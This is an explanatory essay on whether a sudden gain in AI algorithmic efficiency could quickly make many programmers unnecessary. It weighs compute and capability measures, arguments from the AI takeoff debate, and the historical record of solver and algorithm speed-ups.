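# Could a Jump in Algorithmic Efficiency Suddenly Make Many Programmers Unnecessary?

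## The scenario and the measures behind it

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and code and can answer questions, write prose and program. Developers make these models more capable partly by using more computing power and partly by finding better methods and data, which get more out of the same computing power. Improvement in methods and data is called algorithmic progress, or software progress, since much of the gain may come from the data. This progress is usually gradual. In the scenario considered here, a gain is so large and sudden that AI running on computers already installed could take over much of programmers' work within months.

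New hardware could hardly cause a surprise like that, because a data center that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Better software needs no construction, so if someone found a way to get ten times as much out of the same chips, the existing stock would in effect be ten times larger as soon as developers had trained new models. People who worry about this call it an overhang, meaning installed computing power that better software could suddenly put to much greater use.

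For such a gain to make many programmers unnecessary, four things have to happen:

1. A large gain in efficiency arrives quickly.
2. It carries models past the level of ability that most programming work requires.
3. The chips already installed can run enough copies of those models.
4. Employers then need fewer programmers.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A tenfold gain that takes three years to arrive gives everyone time to adjust. A gain could come overnight and still leave models unable to do the work. Or the models could be good enough, but one programmer's work could take so much computation that the world's chips support only a fraction of the copies needed. Employers might respond to cheaper software by ordering more of it, or might take years to reorganize. Since the scenario requires every condition, it can't be more probable than the least probable one.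 But the conditions are partly linked. A hundredfold gain has a better chance than a threefold one of making models good enough at programming, and if it also reduces the computation needed to run them, the same chips can run more copies.

### Compute, and what better software does to it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model, and it largely determines how good the model is. Inference compute is the computation the finished model needs each time it handles a request. It determines how many copies of the model a given stock of chips can run.

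People who estimate efficiency gains sometimes conflate training and inference. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, two for training and one for inference. Their halving times are similar, at 8, 6 and 7½ months, but the agreement means very little because the estimates measure different things.

The usual graph of software progress plots capability against training compute. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. The line slopes upward because more compute gives a more capable model. In the simple version that Epoch AI draws in a primer on software progress, a better method shifts the whole line to the left, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. After a tenfold gain, a model that used to need 10²⁵ FLOP needs 10²⁴.

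A tenfold efficiency gain also means that a developer still spending 10²⁵ FLOP can train a model that would previously have taken 10²⁶. Its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over some reference year's methods, has risen tenfold without any new chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls getting the same performance for less compute the "access effect" and getting more performance for the same compute the "performance effect".

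For programmers' jobs the performance effect matters more. If existing models can't do most of a programmer's work, then training them at a tenth of the cost gives the world cheaper models that still can't do it. More companies could afford to build one, but no programmer would be any easier to replace. Only a rise in capability gets models over the bar. (Once they are over it, cheapness counts again, this time the cheapness of running them.)

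The same shift to the left raises capability a lot where the line is steep and very little where it is nearly flat. Pilz and colleagues also distinguish performance, such as accuracy at predicting the next word, from capabilities, such as being able to solve coding problems. Performance tends to improve smoothly, while a capability may appear abruptly. A modest shift could therefore, in principle, produce an important new skill, while a large one could fall between two thresholds and change little that an employer would notice.

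### Catching up and pushing ahead

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model reached. It is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can take a score that a model achieved in 2024, for example, and find the least compute anyone has since used to match it. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain available to developers training the most capable models. It is much harder to measure, because the natural comparison is with a model that nobody built, one trained with last year's methods at this year's scale.

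The two measures can differ greatly. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. On the catch-up measure, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold. But it didn't help anyone who wanted a model better than the teacher, and the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

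The scenario must start with a sudden gain at the frontier, because no earlier model has done the whole job that the new one would take over. Fast catch-up is therefore weaker evidence for the scenario than it appears from the headline numbers. Catch-up would matter more afterwards, when developers tried to make a capable but expensive model cheap enough to run millions of copies.

### Putting a size on one improvement

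The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match its effect without using it. The term comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They compared the scores of two models trained with the same compute, C, after adding the improvement to one of them. They then estimated C′, the compute needed to reach the higher score without the improvement. The gain is C′/C.

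One of their cases is Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

The size of a measured gain depends on the test. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human preferences, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 3,900× for following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. A large gain in one domain may not carry over to programming. An advance that helped only with code would barely register on a general test, but programmers could still notice it. The gain from some improvements can also grow with the compute used. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent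 Algorithms* gives the example of a method worth 2× at small scale and 1,000× at large scale.

Some advances also increase the compute needed to run a model. Davidson and colleagues looked at LATS, an agent system that organizes a model's attempts at a problem and lets it learn from its mistakes. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, LATS improved performance as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would, but it used about 80 times as much inference compute. An advance like this supports the scenario by helping models reach the required level of ability, but it also works against the scenario because the installed chips can run only about one-eightieth as many copies.

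This trade has become common. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. One is further training, called post-training, which now includes reinforcement learning for reasoning. Another is letting the model work through intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more inference compute each time. Such techniques can also spread fast. In the cases Davidson and colleagues studied, any extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run.

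### How many years is a jump worth?

Whether a tenfold gain is a shock depends on how fast efficiency was improving anyway. Suppose it normally multiplies by g each year. After t years it has multiplied by gᵗ. To find how long normal progress would take to deliver a gain of G, set gᵗ = G and solve for t:

jump size in years = ln(G) / ln(g)

A tenfold gain equals about 2.1 years of progress at a normal rate of 3× a year (ln 10/ln 3 = 2.303/1.099), or exactly one year at 10× a year. Both rates fall within the wide range of published estimates. The other gains in the table come partly from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI quotes him as saying that leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and once in a while one of about 10×.

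| Gain | Jump size if the normal rate is 3× a year | Jump size if the normal rate is 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2× | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 10× | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100× | 4.2 years | 2 years |

The faster algorithmic efficiency normally improves, the smaller a jump any single discovery represents relative to the trend. Evidence of rapid average progress therefore doesn't straightforwardly make a sudden break more likely. The average also already includes the big discoveries. If companies find a tenfold multiplier every few years, those finds are part of the reason the normal rate is as high as it is, and the next one may only continue the trend.

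The formula covers only software. Capability also rises because developers keep spending more, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5× a year. If software improves 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year, and a tenfold gain brings the next generation of models forward by about ten months. If software improves 10× a year, the same gain brings it forward by about seven months. These figures assume that the whole gain arrives at once and works at full scale, which is the most favorable case for a jump.

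### Measuring capability

The graph also needs a scale for its vertical axis. Single benchmarks are a poor choice, since they stop telling models apart once everyone scores near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks with a method from educational testing, where students may have sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

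1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so that a model exactly as capable as the benchmark is difficult should score 50%. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the units are arbitrary: the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by decree. The calculation uses no information about compute or release dates, which is helpful here, because a jump in the index can't be something that assumptions about steady progress put there or smoothed away.

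The top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a model that beat all its predecessors by 14 points would be a year's jump in one release. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to the benchmarks, and that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being excellent in its own field. For a question about programmers that is a real weakness, though there is also a version of the index for software engineering alone. Anthropic has an in-house version too, the AECI, which figures in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

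The time horizon is closer to programming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3 it was around 110 minutes, and the figure for the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

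When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, but some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sudden jump in the time horizon could mostly reflect a range of task lengths over which difficulty hardly changes.

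Noise can also produce a jump in the estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the best model two months before. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remaining tasks could show its limits. METR's update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

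### Tasks, jobs and who counts as a programmer

The tasks in METR's original set are self-contained and have a clear test of success. In a programmer's job, as Lee notes, tasks overlap, goals change, and people may disagree about whether the work was done well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the models to a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, and states that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay that relies on internal data from OpenAI and Google, argues that the tasks AI completes in real research work are far shorter than the horizons imply.

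Doubling the time horizon also does not mean doubling the automation. METR (2026) explains that a better model may need a human half as often but will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each rescue takes more work. Some tasks are worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Being "past the level that most programming work requires" is therefore a demanding condition, and a model can meet it for most tasks well before it meets it for most jobs.

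US statistics can also mislead because they count computer programmers separately from software developers. In *Computer Programmers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines programmers narrowly, as people who turn the designs of software developers and engineers into working code. They held 121,200 jobs in 2024. Software developers, who design the applications, held 1,693,800, about fourteen times as many, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The bureau's broader category in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* had 1,895,500 jobs. The scenario concerns everyone who writes software for a living, so in the US it covers both programmers and developers, about 1.8 million jobs. The bureau also expects some of the more skilled programming tasks to move from programmers to developers, so a headline about vanishing "computer programmers" may describe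 a small occupation whose work has partly moved to a larger one.

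## Arguments for and against a sudden jump

In 2010 a common argument for human-level AI started from hardware. Computers would match the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and once such power was cheap, somebody would write the software within another twenty years. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered what would follow if the software turned out to be the hard part. ("Singularity" is a name for the upheaval that might come with AI more capable than people.)

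Sandberg gave the gist in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but AI had not improved anywhere near as much. Sandberg inferred that AI was short of ideas, and that ideas are hard to hurry. Researchers have to wait for the result of one experiment before they can build on it, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten. From there the argument goes like this:

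1. Human-level AI requires inventions that extra money and extra researchers can't speed up much.
2. Hardware keeps getting cheaper while everyone waits for those inventions.
3. When the last invention arrives, the available hardware is therefore far more than one human-level AI needs.
4. Anyone can copy software, and it does more work when it has more hardware.
5. So a great many copies, or much faster ones, can start work almost at once.

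If the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives ten years after the hardware was good enough, a budget that would once have run a single AI will run 32. After a twenty-year delay, it will run about a thousand. Salamon (2011) made a similar point about speed: AI whose software arrived late might think much faster than people from the start. If the software arrives early, the first AI takes up nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and further growth depends on getting more chips. The title of Sandberg's post refers to this argument.

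Steps 2 and 4 were very likely to be right. Step 1 explains why the software might arrive late, but its arrival would be sudden only if the hardware weren't already running something nearly as good. If AI with nine-tenths of the inventions could do nine-tenths of the work, people would put it on all those chips, and the last invention would add only the final tenth. The argument therefore depends on an unstated premise that an incomplete set of inventions is almost useless. Sandberg's post describes this scenario, with a long run of disappointing AI before the insights fit together, but gives little reason to expect it.

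### One algorithm

One reason to expect a sudden jump would be that intelligence is simple. The research group AI Impacts sets out this "one algorithm" argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) People discover a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps in one, so if it is also very valuable, each step must add a lot of value. Intelligence might be simple, since evolution arrived at human intelligence fairly quickly and the kind of thinking that playing Go requires may be most of what other intellectual work requires.

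If nobody has found the algorithm yet, finding it could cause a jump. But if deep learning, the method behind today's AI, already is the algorithm, the remaining work is mostly hardware and adjustment, which would normally mean steady progress. AI Impacts considers the argument weak in any case, because people have invented plenty of simple things and large jumps in technology are still rare.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like a brain, defends a much stronger version of the argument for a sudden jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects language models to stall and a different kind of AI to overtake them. His evidence is the human cortex, which repeats roughly the same structure about 100 million times and, in his view, runs a single learning algorithm. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into a small genome. Little evolved between chimpanzees and people, yet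 a brain that evolved on the savannah could manage farming, science and rockets without any redesign. Nobody knows how the cortex does this, so at least one important learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind would need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card, for training as well as for running. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he treats the computation that the human brain performs as an upper bound. Training would then take about a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. A thousandfold gain equals more than six years of progress at 3× a year, and the jump would be larger still because the new AI would also be far more capable than the 2022 models. The world's chips could then run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed. Byrnes thinks that once the new approach did anything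 impressive, it would take at most about 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years, to surpass people in nearly everything, including programming. His argument doesn't depend on AI that improves itself.

He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcase example shows that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but they weren't spending billions of dollars looking for it.

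In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that a new approach might appear but doubts that it would arrive suddenly. He expects its first version to be crude and wasteful, but useful enough that developers would run it on enormous clusters, perhaps in combination with language models. He thinks this would happen more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming card. Even a simple approach can take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain much of how a modern language model works, but researchers took many years to work it out.

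Two other commenters discussed whether partial versions are useless. One argued that evolution works by small changes, each of which generally has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm must have been useful at every stage. The other replied that engineers developed the steam engine from cruder engines that worked, but somebody who copies a finished one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Researchers who reverse-engineer the brain could be in the same position.

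Byrnes answers that partial versions might work, but not well enough to do anything language models can't already do, so almost nobody would pay attention until the approach was nearly complete. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the world's best players. Greenblatt replies that, if the comparison holds, language models will already have automated a substantial share of human work when their successor arrives. For programmers, the jump would then suddenly complete a change that had been under way for years.

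How fast a new approach would mature also depends on how much refinement it needs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes two schools of thought. One holds that researchers soon get close to the most efficient way of doing a given thing with the data and hardware they have. The other holds that many small improvements remain, which together would raise efficiency by orders of magnitude but take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes leans toward the first view and thinks the history of language models weakly supports it. If he is right, language models have little inefficiency left for a discovery to remove, so a big jump would have to come from a different kind of system.

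### Many small steps

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a single discovery is unlikely to produce such a jump, because most innovation consists of many small advances and a few bigger ones. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the most-cited papers get a relatively small fraction of all citations, and that the pattern looks the same in every field. If research progress came in big lumps, a few papers should collect most of the citations. He also recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. And big ideas tend to need many small ones before they work, which spreads their effect over time.

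The citation evidence is rather indirect. A citation shows that a researcher found a paper relevant, but a method that cuts compute tenfold may get no more citations than one that cuts it by a fifth. The locomotive record is better evidence because it measures performance. But a railway had to buy the latest locomotive to benefit from it, while an AI company can use a new training method on the chips it already has.

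Hanson accepts that lumps exist. He called AlphaGo one, and said it was in line with those of the previous 70 years of computing. He also thinks that intelligence consists of many tools, none fully general, so no single insight could supply them all. Language models make that harder to believe, since one model can write code, translate and do mathematics. Still, as Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI companies pay billions of dollars a year for data from human experts, which fits Hanson's view better than it fits the discovery of one algorithm.

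In the same interview, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. He saw no sign that the AI boom of the time differed from earlier ones. A later post of his, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, still placed the next great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries". These timelines now look much too long. Seven years after the interview, AI models complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours.

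That doesn't refute Hanson's argument that progress comes in small steps, though. He got to a century by combining that belief with another, that AI still had most of the way to go. He could be wrong about the remaining distance, or about how fast the steps would come, and still be right about their size. For example, a company that found a 1.2× improvement every month would have a more than tenfold gain after thirteen months without taking a large step.

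### A slightly worse version first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion about jumps despite expecting very different timelines. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI is easier to build than the AI itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. That version would already be very valuable, so its owners would use it, and the better one would arrive in a world that AI had already changed. If a company can raise the money to train an AI that transforms everything, it was probably worthwhile for somebody to spend half as much on a weaker one six months earlier.

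Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, but he means slow only by comparison. He defines it as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for a sudden takeoff since before 2010, responded to the essay passage by passage and then debated Christiano in a chat log published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He grants that a slightly worse version usually exists, but denies that its effect is only slightly smaller. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, physicists had a nearly identical pile of uranium and graphite that produced very little power. AlphaGo contained few new ideas but broke the trend in computer Go. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

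The reactor shows how sharp such a threshold can be. If each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 further splits, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original strength after 10,000 rounds. With an average of 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. But in a chain reaction each round of splits causes the next, so the natural comparison is with AI that speeds up AI research. Without such feedback, a 0.2% improvement need not change much.

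Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful in the way AI companies select their models, and that traits nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly. He was less sure of the facts about AlphaGo, but he expected spending to explain a good deal of the jump. Big advances are easier in areas where few people have spent much money, as was the case with Go before DeepMind. Programming in 2026, by contrast, is one of the things AI companies try hardest to improve. A discovery that many well-funded teams are looking for will probably have close predecessors. This objection applies less to Byrnes's breakthrough, because he expects it in a neglected area.

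The two men also disagreed about programming. OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes code, and Yudkowsky thought it had appeared out of nowhere at a surprisingly high level. Christiano agreed that it was a radically better demo, but it still seemed almost useless to him. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", because developers tend to build the first version of something somewhat before it would have a big impact. So far, the fairly steady growth of time horizons favors Christiano. But time horizons measure ability, and Yudkowsky's main complaint was that a smooth rise in ability needn't have smooth effects.

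Progress that is gradual in Christiano's sense could also be fast enough to overwhelm a workforce. He guessed that AI's impact would double in about a year around the time its output becomes comparable to people's. If AI at first produces a tenth as much software as programmers do and its output doubles every year, it overtakes them in three years and four months.

### What copying adds

Copying seems to be the part of the software argument most specific to AI. Once a developer has made one capable system, a million copies cost very little beyond the chips to run them on. AI Impacts calls this argument "deployment scaling". A related argument, "train vs. test", is that finding a good design probably takes far more computation than training one system, and training far more than running it. Whoever finds a good design should therefore have enough hardware to train and run huge numbers of AI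 systems.

AI Impacts replies to both that almost every product takes much more effort to make the first time than it does after that, and that software has always been easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without causing a jump in anything that matters, because those computers already had a slightly worse audio player.

Running many copies of a model amplifies a jump in capability but doesn't create one. If a million copies of a model each finish 10 programming tasks a day, switching to a model that finishes 11 raises output from 10 million tasks to 11 million, the same 10% gain as for a single copy. If the old model couldn't do this kind of task at all, output goes from zero to 11 million tasks a day as soon as the new copies are running. A single copy would also have jumped from zero, but running a million of them makes the jump matter to the whole economy.

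This is the same weak point as in step 5 of the software argument. Chips that were idle or doing much less valuable work would leave more room for a sudden change than chips already running last year's language model.

### Smooth ability, abrupt replacement

A job can disappear suddenly even if the AI that takes it over improves at a constant rate. AI Impacts calls this argument "uneven skills". To replace a person completely, an AI has to be good enough at everything the job requires. By the time its worst skill is good enough, it will be far better than a person at some of the job's other skills.

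A hypothetical programming job needs five skills and divides its time equally among them. A score of 100 in a skill is good enough. An AI starts with 120 for writing code, 100 for testing it, 90 for finding bugs, 80 for understanding an old codebase and 70 for working out what the client wants. Every score rises by 10 points a year. The last two columns show the human working time still needed for the same output, excluding time spent managing the AI.

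| Year | Lowest score | Skills at 100 or more | Human time if one worker must do the whole job | Human time if people and AI can share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 2 | 100% | 60% |
| 1 | 80 | 3 | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 90 | 4 | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 100 | 5 | 0% | 0% |

If nobody can divide the job, the AI replaces no one for three years and then replaces the worker all at once, even though its scores rose by the same amount every year. By then it scores 150 for writing code. Someone who looked only at employment would see a sudden drop and might wrongly attribute it to a breakthrough.

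The main counterargument at AI Impacts is that sharing work between people and machines removes most of the shock of a sudden jump. New technology usually helps people before it replaces them. Drivers have long used computers to navigate, for example, so self-driving cars won't bring a leap in navigation. But some skills are hard to share. A driver can't use a computer's very fast reactions if the computer can't drive safely. Programming seems easier to divide than driving, since a person can write the specification, let a model write the code and then check it. But checking takes time, and when someone has to understand all of the code to check any of it, programming is more like the skills that are hard to share.

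Jobs also differ in how much skill they require. AI Impacts similarly argues against treating human performance as a threshold, because people's skill varies too widely for any single level to count as human. If employers in the indivisible version of the job need scores spread evenly between 90 and 130 for working out what the client wants, the AI replaces the first workers in year 2 and the last in year 6, about a quarter of them each year.

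Heavy spending may also make a jump in value for money smaller. If a gun that fires at 500 meters per second were worth a hundred times as much as a slower one, gunmakers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The buyer would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would not rise much. Similarly, if one missing skill keeps AI from doing whole programming jobs, developers have a strong reason to spend heavily on that skill, and the first models that have it may be expensive to run. AI Impacts offers this as theory and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

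A real jump in efficiency would strengthen the threshold effect, but only if it came at the right time. Suppose every employer needs a score of 100 in all five skills and nobody can divide the job. An advance worth two years of progress would then eliminate all these jobs at once if it arrived in year 1. In year 0, the same advance would raise the lowest score only from 70 to 90, and every employer would still need a full-time programmer.

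## The record of algorithms outside machine learning

Researchers have measured decades of progress on ordinary computing problems such as sorting lists, scheduling deliveries and playing chess. Their measurements show how fast software can improve when the computer stays the same, and whether the gains come in small steps, as Hanson expects, or in large ones.

The most famous figure comes from a 2010 passage by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, quoted by brianpeiris in *Algorithms Rule Performance*. The council reported that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speed-up. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000.

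The problem was to find the best values of 1.6 million quantities, subject to about 400,000 limits. It was a linear program, meaning that every cost and limit is a sum of the quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. ("Programming" here means planning, not writing code.) *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) gives the times behind the claim. On one Pentium 4 computer, the 1988 version of a solver called CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. The 82 years are evidently an extrapolation, since 29.8 days on a computer 1,000 times slower comes to about 82 years.

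A factor of 43,000 over 15 years averages 43,000^(1/15) ≈ 2.04 a year, so software alone slightly more than doubled the speed each year. The solver still used the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. Much of the gain must therefore have come from better ways of carrying out that algorithm.

A single problem can't represent a whole field, because its speed-up depends on how badly the old software handled it. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) thought it very likely that Martin Grötschel, the optimization expert who supplied the example, had picked it for its large speed-up. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports an average algorithmic gain of 3,300× across a whole set of linear programs from 1988 to 2004, about a thirteenth of the famous figure. It also reports essentially no improvement in the standard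 algorithms after 2004, so extrapolating the annual doubling from 2003 would have failed almost immediately. In the 1980s, experts had made the opposite mistake of believing that linear programming software was already about as good as it could get.

### Solvers for harder problems

In a mixed-integer program, some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline puts on a route. This usually makes the problem much harder to solve. Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 to 2007, on identical computers, allowing each version up to 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours) for each of 1,892 real-world problems. He multiplied the average speedups from each version to the next, which gave a total of more than 29,000×, or 1.9× a year.

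Two versions of CPLEX brought unusually large gains, nearly 5.5× in 1994 and more than 10× in 1998. At 1.9× a year, a tenfold gain equals about 3.6 years of progress. The 1998 gain came from many small ideas rather than one great discovery. Academics had been publishing useful ideas for thirty years, but commercial solvers had used almost none of them until the CPLEX developers put as many as they could into that release. Small ideas can evidently produce a jump if enough of them go unused for long enough and are then adopted together. A backlog that large seems unlikely in AI, where rival companies have strong reasons to try published ideas quickly.

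The total of 29,000× is much less reliable than the figures for the individual steps. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Lodi that compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly on 1,734 problems and found an average gain of only 67.9×, or 1.3× a year. If every step had used the same problems, multiplying the gains would give the same result as a direct comparison, because the intermediate times cancel out. But Bixby's set changed at each step. He included a problem only if at least one of the two versions being compared could solve it within the time limit, so harder problems entered as the software improved. The product therefore doesn't measure the speed-up on any one set of problems. Lodi's figure is probably too low, since the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the time limit and nobody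 knows how long it would have needed for the rest.

Koch and colleagues ran solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the same modern computer and compared the fastest solver from each generation on each problem. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, the newer solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones, equivalent to gains of 12% and 22% a year. The newer solvers could use eight processor cores at once, which may account for part of the gain. Hardware became about 20 times faster over the same period.

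These averages leave out the problems the old solvers could not solve. Of the 240 problems in a 2017 collection, they failed on 149 even with a full day on the modern computer. The new solvers typically solved these in under two minutes. Koch and colleagues show that including such failures could put the overall speed-up between 37× and 8,125×, depending on the time limit and the penalty for failing. Extra time would not have helped the old solvers much, since they solved only 14 problems between the two-hour mark and the end of the day.

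So a problem can go abruptly from unsolvable to easy, nearly always because of new software. But different problems crossed that threshold at different times, and the number of solvable problems grew with each release. If programming tasks behave the same way, a particular task could suddenly become automatable while the total share of automatable work rose more gradually.

### Big steps on paper, smaller ones in practice

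Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, criticize the president's council for generalizing from linear programming. Using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they collected 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the algorithms that solve the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. About half the families showed little or no improvement, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because the first algorithm needed exponentially many steps and a later one didn't.

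By this measure, progress is very uneven. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, in a study covering about eighty years. One of the problems is finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. In 1977 the obvious method took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Researchers cut this to n² and then n log n within two years, and to n in 1982. For a million numbers, the move from n³ to n² alone is a millionfold gain. But the old method would have needed 10¹⁸ steps, or about 30 years at a billion steps per second, so nobody was using it on lists that long. No further improvement on this measure was possible after 1982, because any method has to look at every number.

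Grace reached nearly the opposite conclusion about lumpiness. She studied logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning, and found that improvement was mostly incremental and fairly smooth over years. Algorithms contributed 50% to about 100% as much to this improvement as hardware did. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Go programs had gained about one stone of handicap a year for three decades.

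The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A programmer who makes an n² method run twice as fast has improved it in practice, but Sherry and Thompson's measure stays the same until someone finds a method whose running time grows more slowly, so it can move only in steps. Grace mostly used practical results such as solving times and game ratings, which include the gains from tuning. Practical results are closer to what an employer would notice, so her record is the better guide here. But a smooth record doesn't rule out a later jump, as AlphaGo showed when it broke the Go trend a few years after she published it.

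Smooth averages can also hide jumps on individual problems. Grace compared the best times for 189 logic problems that appeared in consecutive solver competitions between 2007 and 2011. The average time fell by 19% a year, but the reductions for individual problems over two years were spread almost evenly from zero to nearly 100%.

Competitions are relatively good evidence because the organizers choose the problems before anyone knows how much progress there will be. Grace also reports a set of logic problems that a researcher chose afterwards to illustrate fast progress, one of which took more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001. Studies of solvers have a milder form of this selection bias. Koch and colleagues point out that problems tend to enter a test collection because they were difficult, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, and that developers then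 tune their solvers to the well-known collections. Sherry and Thompson reduce this bias by using textbooks, so their finding that half of algorithm families made almost no progress is a useful balance to the famous speed-ups.

### Why the gain depends on size

A simple way to sort a list compares every item with every other, which takes about n² steps. Better methods take about n log₂ n. The gain from switching depends on the length of the list:

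| Items in the list | Steps at n² | Steps at n log₂ n | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | 100× |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | about 20 million | 50,000× |

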